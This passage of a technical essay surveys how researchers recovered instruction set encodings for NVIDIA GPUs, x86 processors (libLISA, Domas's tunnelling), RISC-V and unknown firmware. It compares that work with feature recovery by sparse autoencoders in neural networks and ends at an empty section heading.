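The second example eliminates the matches at bits 19 and 59, which were coincidences. It also shortens the match at bit 2 from ten bits to eight, because bit 10 is 1 and including it would make the register number 5 + 256 = 261 instead of 5. The first operand therefore occupies bits 2 to 9, which is enough for 256 registers. A second example that also used R9 could have left all three candidates, so variety matters more than the number of examples.

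The method covered four generations of NVIDIA chips (Fermi, Kepler, Maxwell and Pascal). Hayes and colleagues had not finished decoding the next generation, Volta. Automation was worthwhile because the encoding kept changing. For example, partway through Kepler, NVIDIA raised the number of registers per thread from 64 to 256. A register number then needed eight bits instead of six, and every instruction got a new encoding, although the SASS text looked much the same.

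Hayes and colleagues call their method partially automated. They had to tell the program which modifiers are of the same type, because some instructions take two modifiers of one type and their order matters. For example, `PSETP.AND.OR` and `PSETP.OR.AND` do different things. Constants also needed special treatment, since a jump's assembly text shows the address of its target but its bits encode a distance. The disassembler sometimes crashed on instructions with flipped bits, so the bit flipper skipped most of the opcode bits, at the risk of missing operations.

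From Kepler onwards, NVIDIA's compiler inserts scheduling codes that set how long the chip waits between instructions. These codes were a more revealing exception because `cuobjdump` prints each group as one long hexadecimal number without naming its parts, which left no labels to match against the bits. Hayes and colleagues had to split the numbers into waiting times and other signals themselves, and for the meaning of one flag they relied on Gray, who had written an earlier assembler for Maxwell.

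They tested the finished assemblers by converting programs to text and back, and the assemblers reproduced every program. This is good evidence that the encoding is right for the instructions in those programs.

### Exact encoders and their limits

Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, turns the same kind of text-and-bits pairs into a system of linear equations. The arithmetic uses single bits, and addition is XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ. For each combination of an operation, its operand types and its modifiers, the encoding has the form

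$$\mathbf y = \boldsymbol\phi(x)\,W.$$

Here $\mathbf y$ is the 128-bit instruction, and $\boldsymbol\phi(x)$ is a 1 followed by the operand values in binary. The first row of the unknown matrix $W$ is a constant that includes the opcode, and each other row is the pattern that one operand bit contributes. Gai uses Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, to find what the examples determine about $W$.

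The SPARC instruction above shows what this buys. Writing ⊕ for XOR, the codes for `%g0`, `%g1` and `%g2` predict the code for `%g3`:

$$\texttt{8009c006} \oplus \texttt{8209c006} \oplus \texttt{8409c006} = \texttt{8609c006}.$$

The same three examples are not enough to predict the code for `%o0`, because its register number is 8 and none of them uses the bit with value 8. In such cases Gai's program produces no instruction, whereas a program that guessed could produce a wrong one without warning.

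The program reassembled all 3,225 binaries in the main test, for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, without a single wrong byte in the code. Because it had learned from the same binaries, this shows that its rules fit the data exactly, not that they cover new programs. A harder test used two libraries that were new to the Rubin encoder. It could encode 81.5 per cent of the instructions in one and 85.4 per cent in the other, and rejected the rest. Adding 1,504 well-chosen examples covered all the rejected instructions.

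So few examples were enough because engineers built the encoding from fields and reused them, which made the data more regular than most natural data sets. In the main test, the Rubin data contained about 18 million instructions, which Gai reduced to 44,882 independent equations. The other 17.9 million agreed with those equations and added nothing new.

Gai also found places where the disassembler's text is incomplete. On Rubin, `nvdisasm`, a second NVIDIA disassembler, omits the `.PHASE1` modifier from one instruction, although bit 18 encodes it. Two different instructions therefore have the same text, and Gai could detect the omission only by looking at the original bits.

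### Specifications inside the tools

Engineers can read the field positions from a machine-readable description of the instruction set instead of inferring them. `nvdisasm` expands this description while it processes a program, and a public project called DocumentSASS captured the expanded text. The description gives the format of each instruction, the legal values of its operands and modifiers, and the bits that hold them. *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* (Ma and He, 2026) uses it to build a specification of 975 instruction forms for Blackwell. A form is one operation with a particular set of operands.

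They compared their specification and those for three earlier generations with the output of `nvdisasm` on 3.78 million instructions and found no disagreement. This confirms that they interpreted the description correctly, but it could not reveal an error in the description itself, because `nvdisasm` relies on the same one. Compiled programs used only 354 of the 975 forms. Many of the others belong to graphics and other special units, for which NVIDIA's CUDA compiler does not produce code. Someone who learned only from compiled programs would not see these forms and might not suspect that they exist.

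Other engineers have found lists of names in the same tools. *sass opcodes*, an independent reverse engineer's reference page, lists 322 operation names extracted from `ptxas`, the NVIDIA program that translates PTX into native code. The names were obscured only by ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*, a list that the open-source graphics driver project keeps for its developers, mentions someone who collected opcodes from the error messages of `nvdisasm`.

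*EoSS*, by Avalos and Rogers, also tests the recovered specifications on real hardware. ASPLOS, a computer architecture and systems conference, has conditionally accepted the paper for 2027. The system extracts specifications from data embedded in NVIDIA's tools, generates instructions that fit them, patches the instructions into a program and runs it. For each of seven architectures from Volta to Blackwell, the paper reports between 443 and 1,239 classes of instructions that execute. Running the instructions can catch a specification that the hardware does not follow, which comparison with a disassembler cannot do. But an instruction that executes may still do something nobody understands, and the paper lists reverse engineering unusual ray-tracing instructions as a separate use of the system.

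### Meaning after the encoding is known

Much less is known about what NVIDIA's chip instructions do than about how they are encoded. Wan and colleagues' system, NVLift, translates SASS into LLVM IR, an intermediate language shared by many compilers and analysis tools. To translate correctly, it has to reproduce what each instruction does. Wan and colleagues worked out the format and function of 47 of the 108 instructions NVIDIA lists for the Turing generation. Those 47 account for 88.39 per cent of the roughly 90 million instructions in 18 NVIDIA libraries.

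Much of their information came from other people's work: NVIDIA's one-line descriptions, the documentation of similar PTX instructions, earlier reverse engineering, and an index of operations in the Nintendo Switch developer documentation, which covers an older NVIDIA architecture. They treated this information as guesses and checked it on the chip, as they did with `IMAD`. When an instruction used a register that always reads as zero, they could edit the instruction's bits to use an ordinary register and supply a value of their choice.

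Wan and colleagues used NVLift to translate 11 test programs, then ran the translations and compared the results with those of reference versions compiled from the source code. Five matched. The other six stopped with illegal memory accesses, which the researchers attribute to NVLift misinterpreting certain addresses. Gai's 3,225 exact reconstructions contrast with this result, but the two tests are not equivalent. Some of the failures may come from an unfinished translator rather than from missing knowledge of the chip. They still show that much work can remain even when a program's encoding is fully known.

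### How much the labels helped

Gai's equation has almost the same form as the formula for an activation, with operand bits in place of feature strengths and bit patterns in place of directions. But the disassembler prints the operands, so Gai has to solve only for the patterns, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn both the strengths and the directions.

If a tool listed each activation's true features and their strengths, researchers could estimate their directions by ordinary linear regression and would hardly need sparse autoencoders. Linear probes already do something similar, but only for properties that a person has thought of and labelled.

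The decoding of NVIDIA's chips is therefore weak evidence that people can find hidden units unaided. Hayes and colleagues inferred where the fields are, which took ingenuity, but NVIDIA's tool had already printed the name of each operation, its number of operands, and the value of every operand in every example. Later work found that NVIDIA's tools also contained the field positions. To a large extent, these projects extracted an answer that NVIDIA's engineers had written down. Where the tool printed no labels, as with the scheduling codes, people had to do much more of the work themselves. Cases without such a tool would be better evidence, such as libLISA, which was based on the processor itself.

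## Recovering an instruction set from the processor, or from program bytes alone

Without a disassembler, an engineer can put a string of bytes into memory and let the processor try to run it. The processor either executes the string or raises an exception, which is an interruption with a code for the kind of error. These reactions don't name the instruction, but Domas used them in 2017 to find out which strings are instructions. libLISA, by Craaijo and colleagues, also works out each instruction's operands and most of its behaviour.

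### Finding instructions by their length

An x86 instruction can be up to 15 bytes long, and there are $256^{15}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$, strings of 15 bytes. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about $4 \times 10^{19}$ years. Random sampling would cover almost none of them, and following the formats in the manual would miss the undocumented instructions. To skip the bytes that don't matter, Domas used the fact that changing a byte that matters changes either the instruction's length or the exception it causes, while changing a constant operand usually changes neither.

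That only helps if one can measure the length of an instruction nobody has documented. Domas did it with memory protection. An operating system divides memory into pages and can forbid execution in some of them, and the processor raises a page fault when a program breaks the rule. He set up two neighbouring pages, made only the first one executable, and placed the string so that just its first byte lay in the first page:

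```
  executable page | non-executable page
               0f | 6a 60 6a 79 ...    page fault
            0f 6a | 60 6a 79 6d ...    page fault
         0f 6a 60 | 6a 79 6d c6 ...    page fault
      0f 6a 60 6a | 79 6d c6 02 ...    no fault at the boundary
```

If the processor needs another byte to complete the instruction, it tries to fetch that byte from the second page and raises a page fault with that page's address. Domas then moved the string back by one byte and tried again. Here the fault stops once four bytes are in the first page, so the instruction is four bytes long.

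The exceptions also show whether the instruction exists. The processor raises an "undefined opcode" exception for a string that is not an instruction, but a different exception for an instruction reserved for the operating system. An ordinary program can therefore detect reserved instructions without permission to run them.

The search starts with 15 zero bytes. The processor reads the first two as an instruction, so the search increases the second byte: `00 01`, `00 02`, `00 03`. At `00 04` the instruction becomes three bytes long, and the search moves to the third byte. At `00 04 05` it becomes seven bytes long, and the search moves to the seventh. If all 256 values of a byte produce no change, the search resets that byte to zero and moves back to the one before. The last four bytes of this instruction hold part of a memory address and have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, but the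 search needs only about a thousand trials to establish that none of the four bytes matters. Domas called this method tunnelling. It reduced the search to about $10^8$ candidates, few enough to scan in a day.

The result is a list of strings that execute. To find the undocumented ones, Domas compared the list with a disassembler, assuming its developers had worked from the published manuals. He therefore still used a translation tool, but only as a record of what people already knew. His slides say that people had reverse engineered some of the hidden instructions he found, while others had "no record at all". On one processor he found a single instruction that appeared to lock up the whole machine when an unprivileged program ran it, which gave him some evidence of what the instruction does.

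### From one instruction to a whole encoding

Every step of libLISA relies on the same kind of observation. The program supplies an instruction and a processor state, runs the instruction on a real processor inside a virtual machine, and reads the new state. The state consists of 769 bytes of registers and flags, plus any memory the instruction uses. In *Learning instruction set architectures from scratch* (2021), a thesis about an earlier version of libLISA, Craaijo explains that the method requires knowing how to execute an instruction and observe the state, but nothing about how instructions are structured.

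libLISA goes through the possible byte strings in order. When it reaches a valid instruction, it tries to find the whole encoding, meaning the bit pattern with its operand fields, and then skips every other string that fits the pattern. This can save a lot of work. One x86-64 instruction loads a 64-bit constant into any of 16 registers, which makes $2^{68}$ different strings, and a single successful analysis covers all of them.

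Invalid strings have no encoding to find, so libLISA skips a stretch of them by picking random strings further on and keeping the earliest valid one. It stops when 250,000 picks in a row have found nothing earlier. For valid instructions that it can't analyse, it falls back on a version of tunnelling, which can miss valid instructions. In an example from Craaijo and colleagues, only `1c05` is valid in the range from `1b00` to `1cff`. Their tunnelling tests all the strings that begin with `1b`, finds nothing valid, and increases its step to 256. It then jumps from `1c00` to `1d00` and never tests `1c05`.

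libLISA analyzes a single instruction in three stages, which Craaijo and colleagues call infer, generalize and specialize. The first stage finds which parts of the state affect which others. libLISA runs the instruction on a random state, changes some of the input and runs it again. If changing register BL alters the final value of AL, there is a dataflow from BL to AL. A dataflow records only that the output depends on the input, not which operation produces it. Memory takes an extra step. libLISA lets the instruction fault on missing memory, collects the addresses at which it faulted, and looks for a formula that computes them from the registers.

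libLISA does this for the original instruction and for every version of it with one bit flipped. Hayes and colleagues also flipped bits, but they had a disassembler to print the new operand, whereas libLISA has to notice that a different register now matters.

In the second stage, libLISA guesses the fields from these comparisons. The third stage tests the guess and removes what was wrong with it. Craaijo and colleagues illustrate all three with an imaginary four-bit instruction, 0100, which reads register AX and writes to BX:

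| Instruction | Flipped bit | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | none | AX | BX |
| 1100 | first | invalid | invalid |
| 0000 | second | AX | AX |
| 0110 | third | CX | BX |
| 0101 | fourth | BX | BX |

Flipping the second bit changes the destination, and flipping the third or fourth changes the source. libLISA therefore provisionally treats the second bit as the destination field and the last two bits together as the source field, and writes the pattern as 0baa. To complete the list of sources, it also analyses 0111, which reads DX. The provisional pattern now covers eight instructions.

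If the guess is right, 0110 and 0010 perform the same operation on CX and differ only in where they put the result. To test this, libLISA runs both with 5 in CX. The first puts 10 in BX, and the second puts 37 in AX. The operations differ, so the pattern is too broad. libLISA couldn't have detected this when it flipped single bits, because it compared only dataflows. 0000 does take its input from AX, as expected, but performs a different operation on it.

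To find the bit responsible, libLISA collects many instructions that contradict the guess and compares them with the original. In all of them the second bit is 0, whereas in 0100 it is 1 (the paper prints 0 at this point, evidently a slip). The other bits differ from the original only about a quarter of the time. libLISA therefore fixes the second bit at 1, which gives

$$\texttt{0100} \;\rightarrow\; \texttt{0baa} \;\rightarrow\; \texttt{01aa}.$$

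The final encoding covers four instructions, all of which write to BX. A bit that had looked like an operand bit was part of the opcode. The encoding does not cover the strings from 0000 to 0011, so they are analyzed separately.

This method relies on regular structure in the instruction encoding as well as on running the processor. Craaijo and colleagues point out that in modern instruction sets a bit often serves a single purpose, because designers can then connect it directly to the circuit that selects a register. If a designer had assigned operations and registers to bit strings at random, seeing the effect of flipping one bit would not help predict what other strings do. libLISA could still run any of them, but it would have to analyse them one at a time, and $2^{68}$ is far too many.

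### Working out the meaning

Once libLISA has an encoding, the encoding specifies what each output depends on. To find the formula, libLISA uses counterexample-guided synthesis, in which one part of the program generates a formula that fits all the examples so far and another part tests it on the processor for counterexamples.

If the only example is 2 and 2 giving 4, and the first part proposes multiplication, the second part runs the instruction on random values until it finds a counterexample, such as 3 and 5 giving 8. The first part then looks for a formula that fits both examples. libLISA accepts a formula if it finds no counterexample in up to two million random states. It makes at most two attempts at each encoding, of seven and a half minutes each.

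Evenly distributed random numbers would almost never test some cases. For example, when a processor adds 1 to a 32-bit number, only one value in 4.3 billion makes every bit carry over. libLISA therefore shifts its random numbers left and right by random amounts, which produces many numbers with long runs of zeros or ones. It also occasionally copies one register to another, in case an instruction behaves differently when two inputs are equal.

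The formulas come from 143 templates for numerical results and 553 for yes-or-no conditions. The program derived many of the condition templates automatically, and people wrote the rest. A template such as "_ + _" has gaps, which libLISA fills with inputs or simple constants. It can also join several templates into a decision tree. For instance, a conditional jump adds the jump distance to the instruction pointer if a condition holds and otherwise adds the length of the instruction. Joining templates helps because each piece is easy to find separately, while the whole expression would be far too long to guess.

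libLISA therefore needs no list of instructions, but it does need a list of the things an instruction might do. People can write one because they design processors and know what processors are for. Nobody has such a list for a trained network, and few people would have put Fourier transforms on one for modular addition.

### What five processors yielded

Craaijo and colleagues ran libLISA on two AMD processors, an Intel Xeon, and an Intel Core i9. The i9 counts as two because its performance and efficiency cores have different designs.

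| Processor | Encodings found | Given a meaning | Undocumented | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen 3900X | 118,025 | 89.8% | 2,569 | 7 |
| AMD Ryzen 7700X | 118,019 | 89.1% | 2,570 | 14 |
| Intel i9-13900, performance cores | 118,135 | 89.4% | 0 | 21 |
| Intel i9-13900, efficiency cores | 117,605 | 89.7% | 0 | 13 |
| Intel Xeon Silver 4110 | 117,229 | 89.1% | 0 | 14 |

The percentages follow from the counts in the paper, although its text gives a slightly lower figure of roughly 88 per cent.

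The undocumented encodings on the AMD chips all behave like VPERMQ, a documented instruction that rearranges 64-bit pieces of a register. They differ from it in one bit, which should be 1 but is 0. Craaijo and colleagues suspect that the decoding circuit doesn't check that bit. libLISA did work out what these encodings do, which Domas's search could not have done. The zero counts for Intel may be partly an artefact, because the researchers used an Intel disassembler to decide what counts as documented, and it may recognize instructions that the manuals leave out.

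It is hard to tell whether libLISA's 118,000 encodings are complete. The researchers took 3.19 million instructions from Linux programs such as `ssh` and `gcc` and looked for each one among the encodings. libLISA had found 99.99 per cent of those within its scope and 97.36 per cent overall. The few it missed within scope belonged to extensions that the processors do not support, so it could not have found them. But those instructions used only about 5,000 of the encodings. A second test, on random byte strings, used about 8,000 and gave almost the same result. Both tests are good evidence that libLISA finds common and simple instructions, but weaker evidence that it finds rare and complicated ones.

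The best check on the recovered meanings is a comparison with the earlier model of x86-64, which took eight person-months to extend by hand. On each processor, the two agreed on about 1,500 of that model's instruction variants and disagreed on 21 to 32. The handmade model was wrong in most of the disagreements. For example, it had one group of comparison instructions subtracting in the wrong order. libLISA was wrong in three to seven cases per processor, always because its tests had missed a rare case. One instruction, VPTEST, sets a flag when a 256-bit result is zero. When both operands were the same register, the random states never contained 256 zeros, so libLISA inferred that the flag is always 0, and none of two million tests contradicted this.

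The researchers also built an emulator that uses the recovered meanings to run real programs, including `ls` and `date`. After every step, it compared the predicted state with the real processor's, and all 1.24 million steps in the reported runs matched. The test is demanding because one wrong flag can make a program take the wrong branch. The emulator needed handwritten code for three instructions and treated four others as doing nothing.

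Testing the processor can also answer questions that the manual leaves open. Intel's manual leaves one flag undefined after certain bit rotations, and Craaijo and colleagues wrote a short function that depends on that flag. The function calls the operating system on the AMD 3900X when one register holds a particular value, but never does on the Xeon. About 95,000 encodings behaved the same on all five processors, while several thousand differed in ways that the documentation alone would not reveal.

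### Limits of the method

libLISA does not attempt to synthesize floating-point arithmetic, which the researchers excluded because such results can be approximate. This accounts for most of the failures to find a meaning. It also skips most prefixes, the optional bytes that come before an instruction and can, for example, repeat it or change the size of its operands. Allowing them would have multiplied the running time by at least 84. The emulator shows that this second limit is mostly a matter of cost, because it analyses such instructions individually when a program needs them.

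Even with more computing time, libLISA could not detect effects outside the 769 bytes and the recorded memory, such as a cache flush. It also covers only instructions that ordinary programs may run, because its analysis assumes that an instruction won't reconfigure the processor or remove memory that the analysis relies on.

libLISA's encodings do not correspond to the manual's categories. The earlier model has 3,155 instruction variants and libLISA has some 118,000 encodings, and neither kind of unit fits neatly inside the other. Craaijo and colleagues say that recovering the manual's own encodings would be impossible, because they infer theirs from behaviour while people wrote the manual's from the top down. So even with unlimited access to a working processor, the researchers recovered units that predict behaviour but differ from those the designers listed. This makes no difference for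 an emulator, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted the designers' list, and no complete and trustworthy list exists for x86-64 to check the result against.

Not all of these limits apply to other processors. *InstrSem* (2026), by Hetterich, Thomas and colleagues, infers meanings from execution on several instruction sets, given a small description of each and a program that can run its instructions. It too varies the starting state, looks for short formulas and flips bits of the instruction. It recovered correct meanings for over 97.81 per cent of the 64-bit base instruction set of RISC-V, an open standard. RISC-V has a complete formal specification, which allows a stronger check than any available for x86-64. On LA64, the instruction set of the Chinese chipmaker Loongson, it recovered 136 instructions, which cover about a billion bit strings, in 77 hours. It also found undocumented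 vector instructions, which operate on several numbers at once.

### Timing what no tool names

Some bits of an instruction affect timing rather than the result. The clearest case is the scheduling codes of NVIDIA's chips, which Hayes and colleagues had to interpret without labels from the disassembler. Observations like libLISA's wouldn't help much either, because libLISA does not analyse timing.

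An engineer can instead measure the time with a timing microbenchmark, a very short program that repeats one operation and reads the chip's clock before and after. Suppose that 100 copies of an instruction take 400 cycles, and that they take 600 after the engineer flips one bit of the scheduling code in each copy. That bit adds two cycles of waiting per instruction. If the bits on either side add one and four cycles, the three together look like part of a binary number that sets the waiting time.

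A second experiment shows why the wait is needed. The engineer writes one instruction that produces a number and another that uses it, then shortens the wait between them one cycle at a time. If the answer is right with a wait of four cycles but wrong with three, then at three cycles the second instruction read the register before the first had finished. The chip doesn't prevent this mistake, so the compiler's scheduling code has to.

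Neither experiment requires names, but someone has to suspect that timing matters and measure it. A bit that affects something other than timing, such as which of two programs runs first, could easily be mistaken for one that does nothing.

### Program bytes without a processor

Sometimes an engineer has a program but no processor that can run it. The program may be firmware copied from an unfamiliar device, or a software maker may have hidden it on purpose by translating it into an invented instruction set and supplying an interpreter to run it. This comes close to removing the oracle while leaving the other three conditions in place, since the code is still discrete and finite and somebody designed it.

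Chernov and Troshina (2012), in *Reverse engineering of binary programs for custom virtual machines*, described what an analyst can learn from the bytes of such a hidden program before studying its interpreter. They started from what compilers usually produce. The last instruction of a program's code is probably a return, which ends a subroutine and goes back to where it was called. Returns also tend to separate subroutines, so a call instruction should often contain the address right after a return. Once the analyst has candidates for returns, calls and jumps, other patterns may follow. Copying between memory locations takes a load and then a store, and arithmetic or comparison usually comes shortly before a conditional jump. Chernov and Troshina presented this as partial reconstruction that could make the later study of the interpreter easier.

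Pettersen and Morrison (2024), in *Call graph discovery in binary programs from unknown instruction set architectures*, turned the argument about calls and returns into a score. The program tries pairs of frequent opcodes, one as the call and the other as the return. For each pair it computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{2V + P}{3C},$$

where $C$ is the number of instructions with the supposed call opcode, $P$ is the number of those whose operand points to an instruction in the program, and $V$ is the number that point to a place just after the supposed return. A perfect pair would score 1.

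For a MIPS build of the program OpenVPN, the correct pair scored highest, at 0.866, and the next candidate scored 0.449. The result was less clear for a build for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set. The call instruction appeared about 1,600 times, but only about 400 of the calls led to a place just after a return. If all 1,600 pointed to some instruction, the score would be $(800 + 1600)/4800 = 0.5$, and the paper gives 0.478. An incorrect pair scored higher, at 0.612. It had the right call instruction, but in place of the return it had an instruction that does nothing, which the compiler often put before the start of a function.

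Results for the command-line program cURL were equally mixed. The correct pair ranked first by a wide margin on AArch64 but was not among the top five on MIPS. The recovery program considers only the most frequent instructions as possible returns, and the true MIPS return, with about 200 occurrences, was not frequent enough. The MIPS build also contained only about 40 direct calls, and the correct pair came first when the researchers recompiled cURL with settings that made such calls more common. On x86-64, where instructions vary in length, no pair scored above 0.001.

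Even these results required the user to supply the instruction length, the lengths of the two opcodes, the byte order, and where the code begins and ends. Pettersen and Morrison took these values from the processors' documentation and from standard tools, which someone with a truly unknown instruction set would not have. The instruction length may be possible to guess, because when they tried different lengths on four of the programs, the correct one gave the highest score every time.

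In *Discovery of Endianness and Instruction Size Characteristics in Binary Programs from Unknown Instruction Set Architectures*, Andreassen and Morrison (2024) tried to find such settings from the bytes: the byte order, whether all instructions have the same length, and that length if they do. They trained classifiers on programs for many known processors and tested each on an instruction set left out of its training.

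Byte order shows up in small numbers. A processor that stores the most significant byte first writes the two-byte number 1 as `00 01`, and one that stores it last writes `01 00`. Counting these pairs, and two similar ones for numbers just below zero, is nearly enough to tell them apart. For the length, Andreassen and Morrison compared the sequence of bytes $s_1, s_2, \dots$ with a copy of itself shifted by $k$ places:

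$$f(k) = \operatorname{corr}(s_i,\, s_{i+k}).$$

If every instruction is four bytes long, the opcode tends to be in the same position in each one, so bytes 4, 8 or 12 places apart resemble each other more than bytes at other distances do. Regularly spaced peaks in this similarity suggest that instructions have a fixed length, and the distance between peaks suggests that length.

| Property | Best classifier | Always giving the commonest answer |
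|---|---|---|
| Byte order | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Fixed or variable length | 86.0% | 58.1% |
| The length, if fixed | 88.0% | 68.0% |

The results in the last two rows are based on few cases. The data had one program per instruction set, and the paper lists 25 sets with a known fixed instruction length. An accuracy of 88 per cent therefore means 22 correct answers, whereas always answering 32 bits would give 17. Two of the three failures were unavoidable because only one instruction set in the data had 24-bit instructions and only one had 128-bit instructions, so the classifier had no example of either to learn from. However, these are the best results among nine kinds of classifier, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Andreassen and Morrison leave the number of registers and the encoding of opcodes to future work.

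Researchers have recovered whole encodings and most of the behaviour from the processor, but only the general format and, in favourable cases, two opcodes from bytes alone. Some of this gap may exist because little work has been done on bytes alone. Pettersen and Morrison describe their research as the first published on its specific topic, and stronger statistical models could probably find more. But no method could close the gap completely. Suppose two processors are identical except that code 1 means addition and code 2 subtraction on the first, and the reverse on the second. The same bytes are a valid program for both, so nothing in the file determines which processor the program was for. An analyst can only argue from what programs usually do, such as counting up in loops more often than down. Calls and returns are easier to identify because a call contains the address of another place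 in the same file, while the difference between AND and OR leaves hardly any such trace.

Training a sparse autoencoder is similar, because its loss function doesn't depend on what the network does next with the activations. Researchers can run experiments on the network afterwards, but the latents are learned from recorded activations, much as Chernov and Troshina's guesses came from the bytes.

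Aznarez and Borgogno (2026), in *No Spec, No Problem*, describe extracting the firmware from a cheap connected vape whose chip has an instruction set with no public documentation. They could read none of it from the bytes alone. The missing information came from a disassembler included in the chipmaker's own software. They built a system that learned the encoding from the disassembler's output, partly with a language model. The system took about two and a half hours and roughly $25 of computing to produce a plug-in that made the firmware readable in a standard analysis tool. An engineer at another company had spent weeks doing the same job by hand, also from the disassembler's output.

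This account comes from a security company describing its own tool, and there are no known right answers to check the firmware results against. On MIPS, where the researchers did know the right answers, the system recovered about 98 per cent of the instructions in a test program, and ordinary code did about 91 per cent of that work without the language model. The model was good at interpreting instruction names but often put fields in the wrong bits, so the researchers used ordinary code to locate bits instead. They next want to replace the disassembler by running candidate instructions on the chip and recording changes in its registers and memory.

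## Whether a network holds a finite, discrete set of features

Hayes and colleagues flipped the bits of known instructions one at a time, and libLISA and InstrSem do the same. A 128-bit instruction has 128 single-bit variants, so an engineer can test every one. These tests usually reveal which bits belong together, so nobody has to try all of the roughly $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ strings of that length.

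A direction in activation space has no finite list of neighbours. In 768 dimensions, a researcher can tilt it by any amount towards any of 767 perpendicular directions, and every tilt gives a new candidate. A grid of candidates would be too large to search, because it would need more than $10^{276}$ directions for every possible direction to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with one of them. Domas cut his search from about $10^{36}$ strings to $10^8$, but he could do that because most bytes made no difference.

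A computer also stores a direction as bits. At 16 bits per number, a direction of 768 numbers takes 12,288 bits, so it has 12,288 variants that differ from it by one bit. But these variants come from the number format, not the network, and most barely change the direction, whereas flipping one bit of an instruction usually changes an operand or the operation.

Continuity also helps because a nearly correct direction gives a nearly correct reconstruction, which lets training improve a poor guess in small steps. This doesn't work for opcodes, since a code with eleven of its twelve bits right may stand for an unrelated operation. But training only moves towards a lower loss, so it finds the true features only if they are where the loss is lowest.

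### How many directions fit

Exactly 768 directions can stand at right angles to each other in 768 dimensions. Small overlaps make room for many more. For two random directions in $D$ dimensions, the probability that their dot product exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size is at most $2e^{-D\varepsilon^2/2}$. A set of $N$ directions has fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so on average fewer than $N^2 e^{-D\varepsilon^2/2}$ pairs overlap too much. If that number is at most 1, some choice of $N$ directions has no such pair at all. The space therefore has room for at least

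$$N = e^{D\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions. The table gives this guaranteed minimum for 768 dimensions and for 2,304, the width of Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B.

| Largest overlap allowed | 768 dimensions | 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,200 | 10 billion |
| 0.3 | 32 million | $3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 0.4 | $2 \times 10^{13}$ | $10^{40}$ |

The number of nearly orthogonal directions has an upper limit, so a set of features represented by such directions would be finite. But the limit is far too high to indicate how many features a network uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their 16,384 features in 768 dimensions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. They also assume that language models have more features than any SAE has latents, though nobody has counted the features.

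Room for the directions is not enough, because overlaps add up. If $k$ features are active at strength 1, the reading for an absent feature is typically off by about $\sqrt{k/D}$. With 34 active features, the average in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, that is 0.21. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, deals with how many dimensions this takes when the directions are already known. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give the usual condition, which in the notation used here is

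$$D \ge C\,k \log(N/k),$$

where $C$ is a constant. Doubling the number of features that exist adds only $C\,k\log 2$ to the dimensions needed, whereas doubling the number active at once nearly doubles the requirement. A layer can therefore represent an enormous vocabulary of features as long as each input uses few of them.

### When sparse data determine the features

Hillar and Sommer go on to the harder problem, in which the directions are unknown too. Write each activation as $\mathbf y = A\mathbf a$, where the columns of $A$ are the $N$ feature directions and at most $k$ of the strengths in $\mathbf a$ differ from zero. One version of their theorem makes these assumptions:

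1. No two different combinations of at most $k$ features produce the same activation.
2. For every possible set of $k$ features, the data include $k+1$ activations built from that set, with strengths drawn at random.
3. The activations contain no noise.

Now suppose that someone finds another dictionary $B$, also with $N$ directions, that reproduces all the data exactly with at most $k$ latents per activation. Then, with probability one,

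$$A = B P \Lambda,$$

where $P$ only reorders the columns and $\Lambda$ only rescales them. This is what "unique up to order and scale" means. Feature 17 may turn up as latent 902, with its direction rescaled or reversed and its strengths adjusted to match, but nothing else can differ. The result does not depend on the algorithm. Any method that reconstructs the data exactly at the right sparsity has found the features.

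The geometry behind the theorem is fairly simple. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on $N$ lines through the origin. A dictionary that uses one latent per activation needs a latent on every line, so a dictionary with $N$ latents has exactly one on each. If two features are active at a time, activations from features 1 and 2 span one plane, and those from features 1 and 3 span another. The two planes intersect along the direction of feature 1. Any other dictionary that works must produce the same planes, and therefore the same lines.

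The first assumption is easy to satisfy in a high-dimensional space. Random directions in 768 dimensions satisfy it for any $k$ up to 384. It fails for the three directions in a plane when $k = 2$, because $\mathbf d_1 + \mathbf d_2 = -\mathbf d_3$ gives one activation two different codes.

The second assumption is much harder to meet. There are about $6 \times 10^{104}$ ways to choose 34 features out of 16,384, so the theorem would require about $2 \times 10^{106}$ activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE on 200 million. Hillar and Sommer present their sample sizes as sufficient, not necessary, and cite experiments in which far less data seemed to be enough. I think a bigger obstacle is that every set of $k$ features has to occur in the data. Features of text are unlikely to combine so freely, since a passage about algebra is always also about mathematics.

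The theorem also compares only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, so a researcher would have to know $N$ and $k$ beforehand. It does not guarantee that training will reach the solution either. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a particular training algorithm recovers every feature, provided that the data come from the paper's statistical model.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that the true features minimise the SAE's loss if they are so sparse that more than one is almost never active, and if no two directions have a positive dot product. The directions in the plane meet the second condition, with dot products of −0.5. But by a standard result in geometry, at most $2D$ directions can meet it in $D$ dimensions, or 1,536 in 768 dimensions, so the proof doesn't cover the heavy superposition that SAEs are supposed to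 undo. For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues conclude that standard SAEs generally fail because the recovered features shrink or vanish.

Experiments with planted features were more directly encouraging. In an early test by the AI safety company Conjecture, the data had twice as many features as dimensions, and some features tended to fire together. An SAE with a suitable sparsity penalty recovered nearly all of them. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought the SAE might reconstruct the data well without finding the features.

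### A false dictionary with a lower penalty

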